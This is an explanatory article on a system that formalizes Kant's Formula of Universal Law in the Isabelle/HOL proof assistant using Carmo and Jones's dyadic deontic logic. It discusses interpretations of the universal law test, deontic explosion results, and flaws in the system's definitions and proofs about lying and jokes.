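# Automated Kantian Ethics: Formalizing the Categorical Imperative in Isabelle/HOL

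## Kant's universal law test and the proposal to automate it

Automated Kantian ethics attempts to write the central rule of Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy in a formal logic, so that a computer can derive moral judgements from it and a person can check each derivation. Lavanya Singh built the system as an undergraduate at Harvard and described it in a bachelor's thesis, *Automated Kantian Ethics*, dated May 2022. In July Singh posted a paper with the same main title, which later appeared in the proceedings of KI 2022, the German conference on artificial intelligence.

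Kant's categorical imperative is a command that binds every rational agent, whatever that agent wants. He stated it in several ways. Singh used the first, the Formula of Universal Law (FUL), which requires an agent to act only on a maxim that the agent can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on. In about 100 lines of code for Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, Singh added the FUL as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation. In this logic, the operator O{A|B} means "A is obligatory in context B". A user describes an action in the logic's notation, and the software tries to prove that the action is obligatory, permissible or prohibited.

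Singh began by observing that software already makes choices with moral weight in medicine, policing and driving. A self-driving car that detects three pedestrians too late to brake will either run them over or swerve into a tree and kill its passenger. Such cases have been debated in philosophy for decades, but Singh complained that people who program ethics into machines rarely use philosophers' findings. The system is a proof of concept, and Singh said it was not ready for deployment because nobody had worked out how to turn a real situation into a sentence of the logic. In the thesis, Singh also proposed that philosophers could use the system to examine their own theories.

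### Maxims and the false promise

Kant's test applies to maxims, not to bare acts such as lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes a maxim as a personal policy with three parts: a type of act, a type of circumstance, and an end the act is meant to achieve. Singh follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in requiring the same parts, and writes a maxim as a triple of circumstances, act and goal. The recurring example is the maxim of falsely promising to repay a loan (the act) when short of money (the circumstances) in order to get cash easily (the goal).

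A maxim must include a goal because the FUL tests reasons. Christine Korsgaard, the Kant scholar on whom Singh relies most, makes this point in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985). She discusses Paul Dietrichson's example of a mother who resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this is not a proper maxim because a baby's weight is not recognizable as a reason for killing it, and without a reason the test has nothing to assess.

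The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the test in four steps. The agent states the maxim, then recasts it as a law of nature under which everyone acts that way in those circumstances. The agent next asks whether the maxim is conceivable in a world with that law and, if it is, whether one could rationally will to act on it there. If the maxim is inconceivable, it contains what Kant's readers call a contradiction in conception, and the agent has a perfect duty not to act on it, one that allows no exceptions for inclination. If the maxim is conceivable but cannot be rationally willed, it contains a contradiction in the will and yields an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others sometimes and to some extent.

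The false promise fails at the third step. The maxim is consistent on its own, since people make false promises every day, but the borrower cannot consistently combine it with its universalized version, in which everyone who needs cash promises falsely. In that world, lenders know such promises are false and stop accepting them. Kant concluded that the universal law would make "the promise itself and the end to be accomplished by it impossible".

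### What kind of contradiction

In that sentence, Kant says that both the promise and its end become impossible, and interpreters have built different readings on these two claims. On the logical contradiction reading, the maxim fails because the act becomes inconceivable. The borrower imagines a world in which everyone makes repayment promises and the practice of making them has died out. On the practical contradiction reading, which Korsgaard defends, the maxim fails because the act no longer works. The borrower wants to get money by a promise while also willing a world in which a promise gets nobody any money. On a third, teleological reading, the maxim fails because it conflicts with natural purposes or with a harmony of human purposes. Korsgaard rejects this reading because the agent need not share those purposes.

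The logical and practical readings both condemn false promises, for nearly the same reason, but they disagree about acts that don't depend on a convention. Promising is a practice with rules, and it could cease to exist if everyone broke them. Killing depends only on the laws of nature, so it remains possible however many people do it. Korsgaard shows the difficulty with a repaired version of Dietrichson's example, in which the mother's maxim is to kill children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. A world where all mothers act on this maxim is horrible but conceivable, so the logical reading finds no contradiction in it.

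Dietrichson proposed to catch such maxims at the fourth step instead. Korsgaard answers that this misclassifies the duty not to kill a child. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where Kant introduced the formula, the fourth step produces wide duties, which give the agent latitude. An agent has no latitude about killing a child, and the law may rightly enforce that duty.

To see whether the practical reading does better, Korsgaard considers a different killer, someone second in line for a job who thinks of murdering the more successful rival. If everyone who wanted a job used this method, the murderer would be the next victim as soon as he held the post. He must stay alive to have the job, and wanting a thing includes wanting to be secure in possessing it. So universalizing the maxim defeats the maxim's own goal. Korsgaard also argues that if candidates regularly killed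 each other, employers would change how they fill posts or keep the candidates' names secret, and murder would stop working as a way of getting hired.

Singh applies the argument from security to the sleep-deprived mother. In willing to sleep, she wills to be alive. If all mothers killed all loud children, she could not be secure in her own life, because her mother might have killed her in infancy. Korsgaard does not make this argument, and it is weaker than her own. The job-seeker faces a future danger, whereas the mother has already survived childhood. The universal practice threatens her only in the past, and only if she was a loud baby. A woman who slept soundly as an infant would be alive in the imagined world and would get her rest. The verdict then depends on one agent's history, which is just what Korsgaard wanted to keep out of the test. Defining security as not having to rely on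 such luck does not seem to solve the problem, because Korsgaard appeals to security only where the agent cannot attain the goal without it, and one night's sleep seems attainable without a guarantee about the past.

Korsgaard acknowledges that her reading also fails to rule out some natural acts. Someone who kills for revenge wants an immediate result and may not care about living securely afterwards. Someone who commits suicide to end his misery achieves that goal even if everyone in his position does the same. She says the test works best on "the temptation to make oneself an exception", where an act succeeds only because most people refrain from it.

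Singh chose the practical reading because it seems able to condemn violence as well as broken promises, and because Singh considers it the canonical one. Korsgaard gives further arguments for it. The philosopher F. H. Bradley had objected that Kant's test forbids charity, because if everyone relieved the poor there would be no poor left to relieve, and the maxim would destroy itself. This objection fails on the practical reading, because the giver's goal was to end someone's poverty and the universalized maxim achieves it. Korsgaard's main argument concerns the word "contradiction". Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it, so a person who wills the end and refuses the means is in conflict with himself. The false promiser has this kind of conflict, because he relies on a false promise to get what he wants while willing a world in which false promises don't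 work.

It is less certain that Kant intended the practical reading. Singh describes the debate as close to settled, but Korsgaard herself finds wording in Kant for all three readings and defends the practical one mainly on philosophical grounds. Stapleford (2007) argues in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that the logical reading is more faithful to the text. The practical reading is attractive to a programmer because it turns the test into the fairly definite question of whether the goal still comes about when everyone acts on the maxim.

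### Why Kant, and not another theory

Singh argues that Kant's moral theory is the most natural one to automate because a machine needs less information to apply it. Singh does not claim that it is the best moral theory, and allows that a finished application might do better with a different one. To judge an act by its consequences, a program needs data about the world before and after the act, a rule for which consequences count, and a way to add them up across everyone affected, so the work grows with the number of people. Virtue ethics is about character, so a programmer must first choose a list of virtues, such as Aristotle's courage and temperance or the Buddhist virtue of equanimity, and then find a way to represent a person's character to a computer. Applying the FUL requires only the form of a maxim, so an act that affects one person has the same representation as an act that affects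 a million.

Kant's test reduces the need for factual prediction, but by less than it first appears. It replaces a forecast of what one act will cause with a forecast of what would happen if everyone did it, which is not always easier to make. To condemn the false promise, the program must be given the fact that lenders stop lending once everybody cheats, a fact about people that logic can't supply. Singh grants that the system needs some factual background but argues that the facts are few and uncontroversial, as they are for lying. Someone must also decide which circumstances belong in the maxim, and Singh acknowledges that a badly chosen circumstance can make the test permit a bad act.

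Singh contrasted the Kantian system with Delphi, a 2021 system that used deep learning to imitate a large collection of human moral judgements. An early version of Delphi told users that they should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. Singh objected mainly that Delphi had no stated theory, so nobody could find the faulty premise behind the answer. Researchers call Delphi's method bottom-up and Singh's top-down. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, see advantages and disadvantages in both and recommend hybrids. Singh did not run the two systems on the same cases, so the comparison covers how a reader can trace a judgement but not which system judges better.

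### What a theorem prover checks

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties and functions as well as about individual things. A user writes definitions, adds axioms and states a lemma, which usually has its own assumptions. Automatic tools search for a proof, and Isabelle accepts the lemma only if every step follows by the rules of the logic. Isabelle can also list the facts a proof used. Singh counts this as the system's form of explanation, because a reader who dislikes a verdict can see which facts it depends on.

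Sentences in Singh's logic are true or false at possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. "I am strapped for cash" is true at some worlds and false at others, while a sentence true at all of them is true however things turn out. Possible worlds allow the logic to represent situations that are not actual, which any test of the form "what if everybody did that?" seems to need.

"If" also has a technical meaning here. In a material implication, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The sentence "if everyone promises falsely, no one lends" is therefore true at any world where at least one person promises honestly, whether or not anyone there lends. In ordinary English, the sentence means that false promising and lending are connected, which a material implication does not require.

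Isabelle guarantees that a conclusion follows from the definitions, axioms and assumptions, but not that these mean what their names suggest. A programmer can give the name "lie" to any condition, and replacing "lie" with "sing" throughout would not affect the proof. Someone has to read the definitions to judge whether a theorem called "lying is prohibited" is about lying.

A correct proof can also mislead when its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a user assumes that every lender believes Ann's promise, and in another line assumes that one lender does not. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so Isabelle will accept a proof that Ann's promise is prohibited and another that it is permissible. Both proofs are valid but vacuous, meaning that their assumptions cannot all be true together, so they show nothing about any case.

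Nitpick, a tool that comes with Isabelle, helps to detect this. It searches for small models, which are arrangements of worlds and people that make given sentences true, and for counterexamples, which make them false. Before adding the FUL as an axiom, Singh used Nitpick to look for a counterexample to it. Nitpick found one with a single world and a single person, which proves that the FUL does not already follow from the underlying logic. After adding it, Singh looked for a model of all the axioms together, and Nitpick found one with one world and two people, so the axioms are consistent. However, such a small model gives little evidence about whether the axioms describe morality well. Each lemma that adds further assumptions also needs its own check, because those assumptions could conflict with the axioms or with each other.

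### Earlier attempts at a Kantian machine

Before Singh, Thomas Powers proposed automating Kant's formula in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006, reprinted 2011). He suggested that rule-based theories suit machines because computers handle rules well, and considered three ways of building the categorical imperative into a machine. The machine could check maxims for consistency and sort them into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. It could use a nonmonotonic logic, which allows a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. Or it could treat a new maxim as a revision to the body of maxims it already held. Dyoub and colleagues note that Powers discussed all three in the abstract and implemented none. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers also warned that the consistency check might forbid only maxims that are obviously contradictory. This would be a problem for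 cases like the false promise, whose maxim is consistent until one universalizes it. Singh addressed the problem by using Korsgaard's reading, which specifies where the machine should look for the conflict.

Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, wrote working code for a different formula, which says never to treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Their models record which people an action affects and what its goal is. An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means also benefits from its goal and no goal harms them. For example, the program forbids Bob from giving Alice flowers only so that Celia will be pleased to see Alice happy. Nobody is worse off, but Alice's happiness is not part of Bob's goal. Bentzen and Lindner described formalizing the first formula as still in effect an open problem,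 which was somewhat too strong, since Moshe Kroy had published a partial formalization in 1976, without a computer implementation. Dyoub and colleagues also list a treatment of the categorical imperative in answer set programming, a form of logic programming.

Bentzen and Lindner also said that their goal was "not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant". Singh quotes the remark and takes the opposite approach, claiming that the system's main merit is its faithfulness to the philosophical literature. Singh also translated Kroy's version into Isabelle to compare the system with it.

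## Dyadic deontic logic, the logic of obligation used

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Singh uses a version by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who first published it in 1997 and have revised it several times. They wanted a logic for contrary-to-duty obligations, duties that apply once someone has broken another duty. For example, there ought to be no dog, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a fence. This example is from *“A new approach to contrary-to-duty obligations” characterized*, a web page by the mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen. Such duties are common in law and ordinary morality. Examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* include fines for overdue books and the apology one owes a friend after hurting her.

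### Why obligation needs a context

Standard deontic logic has one operator, O, where O(A) means "it ought to be the case that A". One of its axioms rules out conflicts, so A and not-A are never both obligatory. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic handles contrary-to-duty obligations badly. The problem appears if we add to the dog example that there ought to be no fence if there is no dog, and suppose that there is in fact a dog. The four sentences seem consistent, and a natural translation is:

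1. O(no dog)
2. O(if there is no dog, there is no fence)
3. If there is a dog, O(fence)
4. There is a dog

In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from obligatory things is obligatory, so the first two lines entail O(no fence). The last two entail O(fence), and the axiom rules out both holding together.

Moving the obligation operator does not help. If line 2 becomes "if there is no dog, O(no fence)", it follows from the fact that there is a dog, because a material implication is true whenever its first part is false. If line 3 becomes O(if there is a dog, there is a fence), it follows from O(no dog), but so does O(if there is a dog, the house is on fire). Either change makes one of the four sentences redundant, although none is redundant in English. Dropping the axiom that rules out conflicting obligations is worse, because a single conflict then implies that everything is both obligatory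 and forbidden.

Even without line 2, lines 1, 3 and 4 together entail that there ought to be no dog and also a fence, though the fence is presumably only needed to contain a dog. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity. *Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2016) lists seven requirements that Carmo and Jones set for a better logic. Among other things, the formalized sentences must be consistent and free of moral conflict, none may follow from the others, and the pragmatic oddity must not appear.

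Their solution makes obligation relative to a context. The first duty becomes O{no dog|⊤}, where ⊤ is a sentence true at every world, so the duty has no condition. The second becomes O{fence|dog}. The logic is called dyadic because its operator takes two sentences, the duty and its context. A duty to have no fence and a duty to have one can both hold without conflict because they belong to different contexts.

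### The five conditions

The logic treats a sentence as the set of possible worlds where it is true. A context is also a set of worlds. A function called ob takes a context X and returns ob(X), the set of propositions that are obligatory in X. The conditional obligation O{A|B} is true when A is in ob(B). Since ob does not depend on which world is actual, a conditional obligation is true at every world or at none.

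Everything else about obligation comes from conditions on ob. The version that Singh builds on has five:

- 5(a): ∅ ∉ ob(X). Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- 5(b): If Y ∩ X = Z ∩ X, then Y ∈ ob(X) if and only if Z ∈ ob(X). Two propositions that agree throughout a context are equally obligatory there, whatever they do elsewhere.
- 5(c), weakened: If every proposition in a nonempty collection is in ob(X), and some world in X makes them all true, then their intersection is in ob(X). Duties combine into one duty if it is possible to fulfil them together.
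- 5(d): If Y ⊆ X, Y ∈ ob(X) and X ⊆ Z, then (Z \ X) ∪ Y ∈ ob(Z). If Y is a duty in a narrow context, then in a wider one it is obligatory that either the narrow context does not obtain or Y holds. For example, if a fence is obligatory given a dog, then it is obligatory without condition that there be no dog or else a dog with a fence.
- 5(e): If Y ⊆ X, Z ∈ ob(X) and Y ∩ Z ≠ ∅, then Z ∈ ob(Y). A duty persists in any narrower context where it is still possible to fulfil it.

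The original 5(c) combined duties even when nobody could fulfil them together. With 5(a), this ruled out conflicting duties. The weakened 5(c) allows such conflicts, as when someone has promised to marry each of two people.

Singh had another reason to want obligations that depend on context. Powers had suggested a nonmonotonic logic for a Kantian machine, and Singh replies that dyadic deontic logic already lets a reasoner retract obligations as the context changes. But 5(e) makes retraction rather rare. If keeping a lunch appointment is unconditionally obligatory, it remains obligatory in the narrower context where a child is drowning nearby, as long as it is still possible to leave the child and go to lunch. Someone has to write the exception into the context of the original duty. The logic was built to handle duties that people have broken, which is a different problem from handling duties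 outweighed by more important ones.

A conditional obligation also does not determine what a person ought to do now. Carmo and Jones therefore define an actual duty, which is relative to what is still possible given people's decisions, and an ideal duty, which is relative to what would be possible if they decided differently. If you have decided to break a promise to a friend, your ideal duty is to keep it and not apologize, while your actual duty is to apologize. One objection, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this makes it too easy to escape a duty. You can still change your mind, so your decision to break the promise should not replace the duty to keep it.

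### The logic inside Isabelle

Isabelle/HOL has no built-in obligation operator. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) supplies one by translating Carmo and Jones's semantics into functions. A sentence such as "there is a dog" becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. "Not A" becomes the function that returns true at exactly the worlds where A returns false. The paper introduces ob as an unspecified function and adds the five conditions as axioms, so proofs can assume nothing else about obligation. A sentence is valid when its function returns true at every world.

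They then proved that the translation is sound and complete, meaning that a sentence is valid in Carmo and Jones's logic exactly when its translation follows from the axioms in higher-order logic. To prove this, they showed how to turn any model of the deontic logic into a model of the translated axioms, and vice versa, while keeping each sentence's truth value at each world. Any counterexample in one logic therefore gives a counterexample in the other. The translation provided the first theorem prover for Carmo and Jones's logic. Singh added the Formula of Universal Law to a later version of this library.

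Soundness and completeness concern only the translation. If the five conditions have an unacceptable consequence, the embedding reproduces it exactly.

### Conditional explosion

In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, Kjos-Hanssen (2017) used only conditions 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) to prove that if A is unconditionally obligatory, then any B logically independent of A is obligatory given not-A. A and B are independent if all four combinations of their truth values are possible.

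Four worlds are enough to follow the proof. Let A be "there is no dog" and B be "the house is blue". Both are true at world 1, only A at world 2, only B at world 3, and neither at world 4. So A is the set {1,2}, B is {1,3}, and the context in which someone has broken the duty is {3,4}.

1. Assume that there ought to be no dog: {1,2} ∈ ob({1,2,3,4}).
2. Narrow the context by removing world 3. The duty is still possible to fulfil, so by 5(e), {1,2} ∈ ob({1,2,4}).
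3. Widen the context again. By 5(d), the world just restored joins the obligatory set, so {1,2,3} ∈ ob({1,2,3,4}). It is now obligatory that there be no dog or that the house be blue.
4. Suppose there is a dog. This new duty is still possible to fulfil, at world 3, so by 5(e), {1,2,3} ∈ ob({3,4}).
5. Within {3,4}, the sets {1,2,3} and {1,3} both contain only world 3. By 5(b), {1,3} ∈ ob({3,4}).

So if there is a dog, the house ought to be blue. Removing world 4 instead of world 3 at the second step gives the conclusion that if there is a dog, the house ought not to be blue. Kjos-Hanssen calls the result "patently absurd", since nobody has given any information about B.

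The third step weakens the duty from having no dog to either having no dog or having a blue house. This seems harmless while having no dog is still possible, because anyone who fulfils the original duty also fulfils the weaker one. The fourth step then applies the weaker duty even when having no dog is no longer possible, so the only good reason for the weaker duty is gone.

The proof also applies when B is "there is a fence". The single premise that there ought to be no dog then implies that if there is a dog, there ought to be a fence, and also that if there is a dog, there ought to be no fence. The second sentence of the original example is therefore redundant, and the duties conflict. This violates two of the seven requirements that Carmo and Jones set for the logic.

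In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) gives a stronger version, which he calls conditional explosion. With 5(a) added, the duty can belong to any context C, and B only has to be possible once someone has broken the duty in C. All of these conditions are axioms in the library Singh uses, and adding another axiom cannot remove a theorem, so the result also holds in Singh's system. Suppose we can prove in that system that Ann ought not to promise falsely when she is short of money. It then follows that if she is short of money and promises falsely, she ought to confess, she ought not to confess, and, provided that it is possible, she ought to rob the lender.

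A consistency check does not reveal the problem. "B is obligatory" and "not-B is obligatory" do not contradict each other in this logic, because the weakened 5(c) does not combine duties that nobody can fulfil at once. Nitpick's model of Singh's axioms has only one world, so it cannot contain both a kept duty and a broken one.

The explosion need not affect contexts where nobody has broken the duty. On the same four worlds, suppose a proposition is obligatory in X when it is true in at least one world in X and in every dog-free world in X. This rule satisfies all five conditions. In the context of all four worlds, having no dog is obligatory, but neither a blue house nor a house of another colour is. The explosion occurs only in contexts where every world has a dog. A proof that false promising is prohibited can therefore still be meaningful, but a proof about what the false promiser should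 do next shows very little.

This seriously restricts a system meant to guide action, because O{A|B} does not refer to an agent, so the wrongdoing in a context can be someone else's. If the system also proves that Bill ought not to plan a murder, then any context in which he is planning one contains a broken duty. Everything possible in that context becomes obligatory, including anything other people might do about Bill.

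### Attempts at repair

The dispute began before Carmo and Jones's first paper was in print. In 1996, Kjos-Hanssen, a student at the University of Oslo advised by Jones, wrote a term paper with a counterexample to the proposal to add 5(e) to the other conditions. Carmo and Jones replied in 2002 by weakening 5(c), which removed that counterexample. The 2017 proof does not use 5(c), so it applies to the weakened system too. According to Kjos-Hanssen, Carmo and Jones had seen that 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) might cause problems together, but they kept all three in the 2013 version, which Singh cites.

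The original 5(c) would not have avoided the problem, because it would combine the duties to have a blue house and not to have one into an impossible duty, which 5(a) forbids. The 1997 system can therefore contain hardly any duties. Kjos-Hanssen proved that with finitely many worlds it has only three kinds of model. In the first, nothing is obligatory. In the second, a proposition is obligatory only if it is true throughout the context. In the third, the only real duty is to avoid one particular world.

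Kjos-Hanssen's own repair, in the 2017 paper, treats 5(d) and 5(e) as belonging to two different notions of obligation. Let F(X) be the set of best worlds in the context X. A proposition is weakly obligatory in X if it is true at all of those worlds, and strongly obligatory only if it is true at those worlds and no others in X. The weak sense supports 5(d) if standards can relax but never tighten as the context narrows. "No dog or a blue house" is then a weak duty because it is true at every best world. The strong sense supports 5(e) if standards relax only when they must.

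Keeping the two senses apart blocks the proof. In the strong sense, "no dog or a blue house" was never a duty, because it is also true at a world with a dog. In the weak sense it is a duty, but the duty need not persist once there is a dog. If nothing favours one house colour over another, both dog worlds are equally good and neither colour is obligatory. If there is a duty to build a fence, the worlds with fences rank higher, as they should. Kjos-Hanssen left rebuilding the rest of Carmo and Jones's system around the two senses to later research. In 2018 he reported that Jake Fennick, a master's student, was implementing the paper in Isabelle.

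Carmo and Jones published their own revision, *Carmo and Jones’ logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised*, in November 2022, a few months after Singh posted the paper on automated Kantian ethics. In April 2026 Kjos-Hanssen found a limited explosion in this system too, and checked the mathematics in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. The argument uses 5(b), 5(e) and a further condition, 5(f). Under 5(f), a proposition that is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in their union.

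His example is an exam with grades from A to F. Assume that if James gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A, and that if he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C. By 5(b), "A or C" is obligatory in both contexts, and by 5(f) it is obligatory given any grade from A to D. Suppose James cannot get an A. A C is still possible, so by 5(e) "A or C" remains obligatory given a B, C or D. By 5(b), James then ought to get a C, even though a B is possible and better.

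This result is milder than the earlier one, since it needs an assumption that favours a C over something else and does not make every proposition obligatory. But it arises in the same situation, when the best outcome is no longer possible and someone has to choose among the rest. The argument does not use 5(d), so removing that condition from Singh's library would not prevent this result if 5(f) remained.

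## The universal law as an axiom, and the proofs about lies and jokes

To build Kant's rule into this logic of obligation, Singh added two types to the existing Isabelle library, which already had a type for possible worlds. One is for people and the other is for open sentences. An open sentence is true or false at a world only once it is applied to a person. For example, "runs" is an open sentence, and applying it to Sara gives "Sara runs".

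### Six definitions

In the definitions below, s and p stand for people, w stands for a world, and → is material implication. Suppose Ann is thinking of making the false promise.

- Maxim: M = (C, A, G). In circumstances C, do act A for goal G. In Ann's case, C is being short of cash, A is falsely promising to repay a loan, and G is getting easy money.
- Willing: will M s ≡ ∀w (C → A(s)) w. A person wills a maxim if they do the act at every world where the circumstances hold. Ann wills hers if she promises falsely whenever she is short of cash.
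- Effective: effective M s ≡ ∀w (will M s ↔ G) w. At every world, the goal comes about if and only if the person wills the maxim. Ann gets the money if she adopts her maxim, and not otherwise.
- Not universalizable: not_universalizable M s ≡ ∀w (∀p will M p) → ¬effective M s. If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective. If everyone promises falsely, Ann's promise no longer gets her any money.
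- Well-formed: well_formed M s ≡ ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))) w. Singh's explanation is that the circumstances do not contain the act or the goal. Being short of cash does not already include making a false promise or getting money.
- Formula of Universal Law (FUL): ∀M, s (∀w well_formed M s w) → (not_universalizable M s → ∀w prohibited M s w). For every maxim and every person, if the maxim is well-formed and not universalizable, it is prohibited.

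The definition of "not universalizable" is Korsgaard's practical contradiction in symbols.

Some details differ from Kant's test as philosophers usually describe it. Only the act is an open sentence, so the circumstances and the goal do not change from person to person. If the circumstances C are "Ann is short of cash", then in the universalized world everyone promises falsely whenever Ann is short of cash. In Kant's version, each person promises falsely when they need cash themselves. Singh could fix this by making the circumstances and the goal open sentences too.

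The goal also doesn't affect whether a person wills a maxim. Someone who makes a false promise whenever they are short of cash wills the maxim, whether they want the money or want to ruin the lender.

It is also unclear whether willing concerns all worlds at once. The definition begins with "at every world", so a person who wills a maxim at one world wills it at all of them. An effective maxim's goal would then have to come about at every world or at none, which is too strict for ordinary goals. However, Singh's proofs in Isabelle contain an expression for a person willing a maxim at a particular world, which suggests that the code may evaluate willing one world at a time.

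### Why some maxims have to be excluded

Singh found that the FUL is inconsistent if it applies to badly formed maxims, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The paper does not explain how the inconsistency arises, but condition 5(a) of the logic, that nothing impossible is obligatory, accounts for it.

The FUL would prohibit the maxim of eating breakfast, when one is eating breakfast, in order to live forever. Nobody lives forever, so the maxim isn't effective when everyone wills it. The paper does not print a definition of "prohibited" for maxims, but the natural one is O{¬A(s)|C}, meaning that in the circumstances the person ought not to do the act. A person who is eating breakfast would then have a duty not to be eating breakfast. No world in that context fulfils this duty, so 5(a) rules it out.

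Singh says that the philosophical literature does not discuss well-formedness, and counts the discovery as evidence that automated ethics can help philosophers. A principle of doing X when already doing X cannot guide action, so Singh concludes it is the wrong kind of principle to test. This seems right, and some such condition is clearly necessary.

### Lies and jokes

Singh's first application answers an old objection that Kant's ban on lying also bans jokes, since people who tell jokes often say false things. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, asks whether an act could be everyone's method of achieving a given purpose. A lie usually achieves its purpose by deceiving someone. Listeners believe what they hear in a given context because people there mostly say what they think, so if everyone lied in that context, lies would stop working. A joke is meant to amuse, and it can do so even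 when everyone knows the story is false.

In Singh's code, a maxim is about lying if its act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and its goal requires someone to believe it. A maxim about joking has the same kind of act, but its goal does not require anyone to believe the falsehood. Singh calls these definitions thin, since they leave out the liar's intentions and the joke's humour. Both lemmas also assume that the maxim is well-formed, that its circumstances hold at every world, and that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. Isabelle proves from these assumptions that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

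Singh calls the last assumption the convention of trust and treats it as common knowledge about how communication breaks down. But it is true for a simpler reason, which is that if everyone knowingly utters the same falsehood, everyone already knows it is false and nobody can be deceived. In Korsgaard's argument, by contrast, some listeners don't know the truth, and they stop believing what they hear because they have learned to expect lies.

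### The murderer at the door

Singh's second application is a case from Kant's 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Altruistic Motives*. A murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend, whom he wants to kill, is at home. Kant says you must not lie, and that if you do, you may be responsible for the consequences, even unforeseeable ones. Suppose you say your friend is out, and he has in fact slipped out without your knowing. If the murderer leaves and kills him in the street, you might justly be accused of causing his death.

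Korsgaard argues that the FUL permits this lie because it would work even if everyone in your position told it. A murderer who hopes to learn something by asking must suppose that you don't know he is a murderer, so he believes you even if he knows that everyone lies to murderers. You could announce in advance that you lie to murderers, because he would not think that the announcement applied to him. The lie would fail if murderers usually announced what they wanted and everyone lied to them, because they would then expect the lie and search the house. Korsgaard concludes that one may lie to a deceiver to prevent what the deception is meant to bring about.

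This argument requires the murderer to be a deceiver. Korsgaard counts him as one even if he only asks whether his friend is in and gives no reason, provided he knows you will assume an innocent reason and relies on it. The argument does not cover a murderer who openly states his intentions. Korsgaard says you should refuse to answer him, though you may lie if he uses force to make you answer. But she also says that refusing is a poor way to deal with the deceptive murderer, because people normally answer such questions and a refusal makes him suspect the truth. Refusing an honest murderer seems likely to have the same result.

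Korsgaard does not think this settles the morality of lying. Kant's other formula, about treating people as ends, forbids every lie, because someone who does not know you are lying cannot agree to it. She treats this formula as an ideal that you should not try to live up to when doing so would make you a tool of evil. Singh's system contains only the universal law formula, so it represents only the part of Korsgaard's argument that permits the lie.

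Other philosophers dispute even that part. In *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, Alexander Pruss argues that the universal law formula does forbid lying to murderers, because a typical Kantian maxim is about a person's actual circumstances. Suppose the maxim is "when a murderer is at your door, lie to him", and everyone follows it whenever a murderer really is at the door. The murderer knows that he is one, so he can expect a lie whether or not you have recognized him. Korsgaard's argument depends on a maxim about the circumstances you believe you are in.

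Singh's definition of willing is closer to Pruss's version, since a person who wills a maxim acts on it wherever the circumstances hold, whether or not they know it. Singh brings in belief through a separate assumption. If a maxim is universalized, and one person believes that a second person believes the circumstances hold, then the first believes that the second does the act. Two more assumptions are that the murderer believes your lie if it protects the victim, and that nobody believes a sentence if they think the speaker is uttering it as a falsehood. Isabelle proves that lying to the murderer is permissible, but the proof uses none of these three assumptions.

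### What the well-formedness condition requires

Singh describes a well-formed maxim as one whose circumstances do not contain the act or the goal, but the formula requires much more. The following consequence comes directly from the printed definitions, not from a published critique of the system.

1. If a maxim is well-formed, C → G is false at every world. A material implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the circumstances hold at every world, and the goal comes about at none.
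2. C → A(s) is also false at every world, so the person never does the act.
3. To will the maxim, the person would have to do the act wherever the circumstances hold. They hold everywhere and the person never does it, so the person does not will the maxim.
4. It is therefore false that everyone wills the maxim. The sentence "if everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective" is then true, because its first part is false.
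5. The maxim is therefore not universalizable, and the FUL prohibits it.

The argument does not depend on what the maxim is about, so the FUL prohibits every well-formed maxim. Ann's maxim is well-formed only if, at every world, she is short of cash, makes no false promise and does not get the money. A maxim of giving directions to lost strangers so that they can find the station is well-formed only under similarly strange conditions, and the FUL then prohibits it too. These maxims even count as effective, because at no world does the person will the maxim or the goal come about.

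Before Singh added the FUL as an axiom, Nitpick found a one-world counterexample to it with these same truth values, where the circumstances are true and the act and the goal are false. On the natural definition of "prohibited", the FUL fails there only because nothing is obligatory at that world, not even something that must be true.

On that definition, the axiom adds hardly anything to the logic. It applies only to acts that the person does at no world, so it forbids only what never happens, which amounts to saying that whatever is true at every world is obligatory. All five conditions on obligation and the FUL hold if a proposition is obligatory in a possible context exactly when it is true throughout that context. But under this rule, no one is ever forbidden to do something they could do in the circumstances. So we cannot use the printed FUL to prove that any such act is prohibited,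 including a false promise that Ann might actually make.

The published proof that lying is prohibited has the same problem even if Singh's public source code defines well-formedness differently from the paper. The proof uses the structure of the maxim, its well-formedness and the assumption that the circumstances hold, and then applies the FUL. It does not use the assumption that the maxim is about lying, or the convention of trust. Singh recommends Isabelle partly because it can list the facts behind a verdict, and none of the facts listed for this verdict concerns lies.

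### The proofs that an act is permissible

The joking lemma has the same assumptions about structure, well-formedness and circumstances as the lying lemma. The proof about lying therefore applies unchanged to jokes, and shows that joking is prohibited. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does in deontic logic, the joking lemma's assumptions contradict the FUL and its proof is vacuous.

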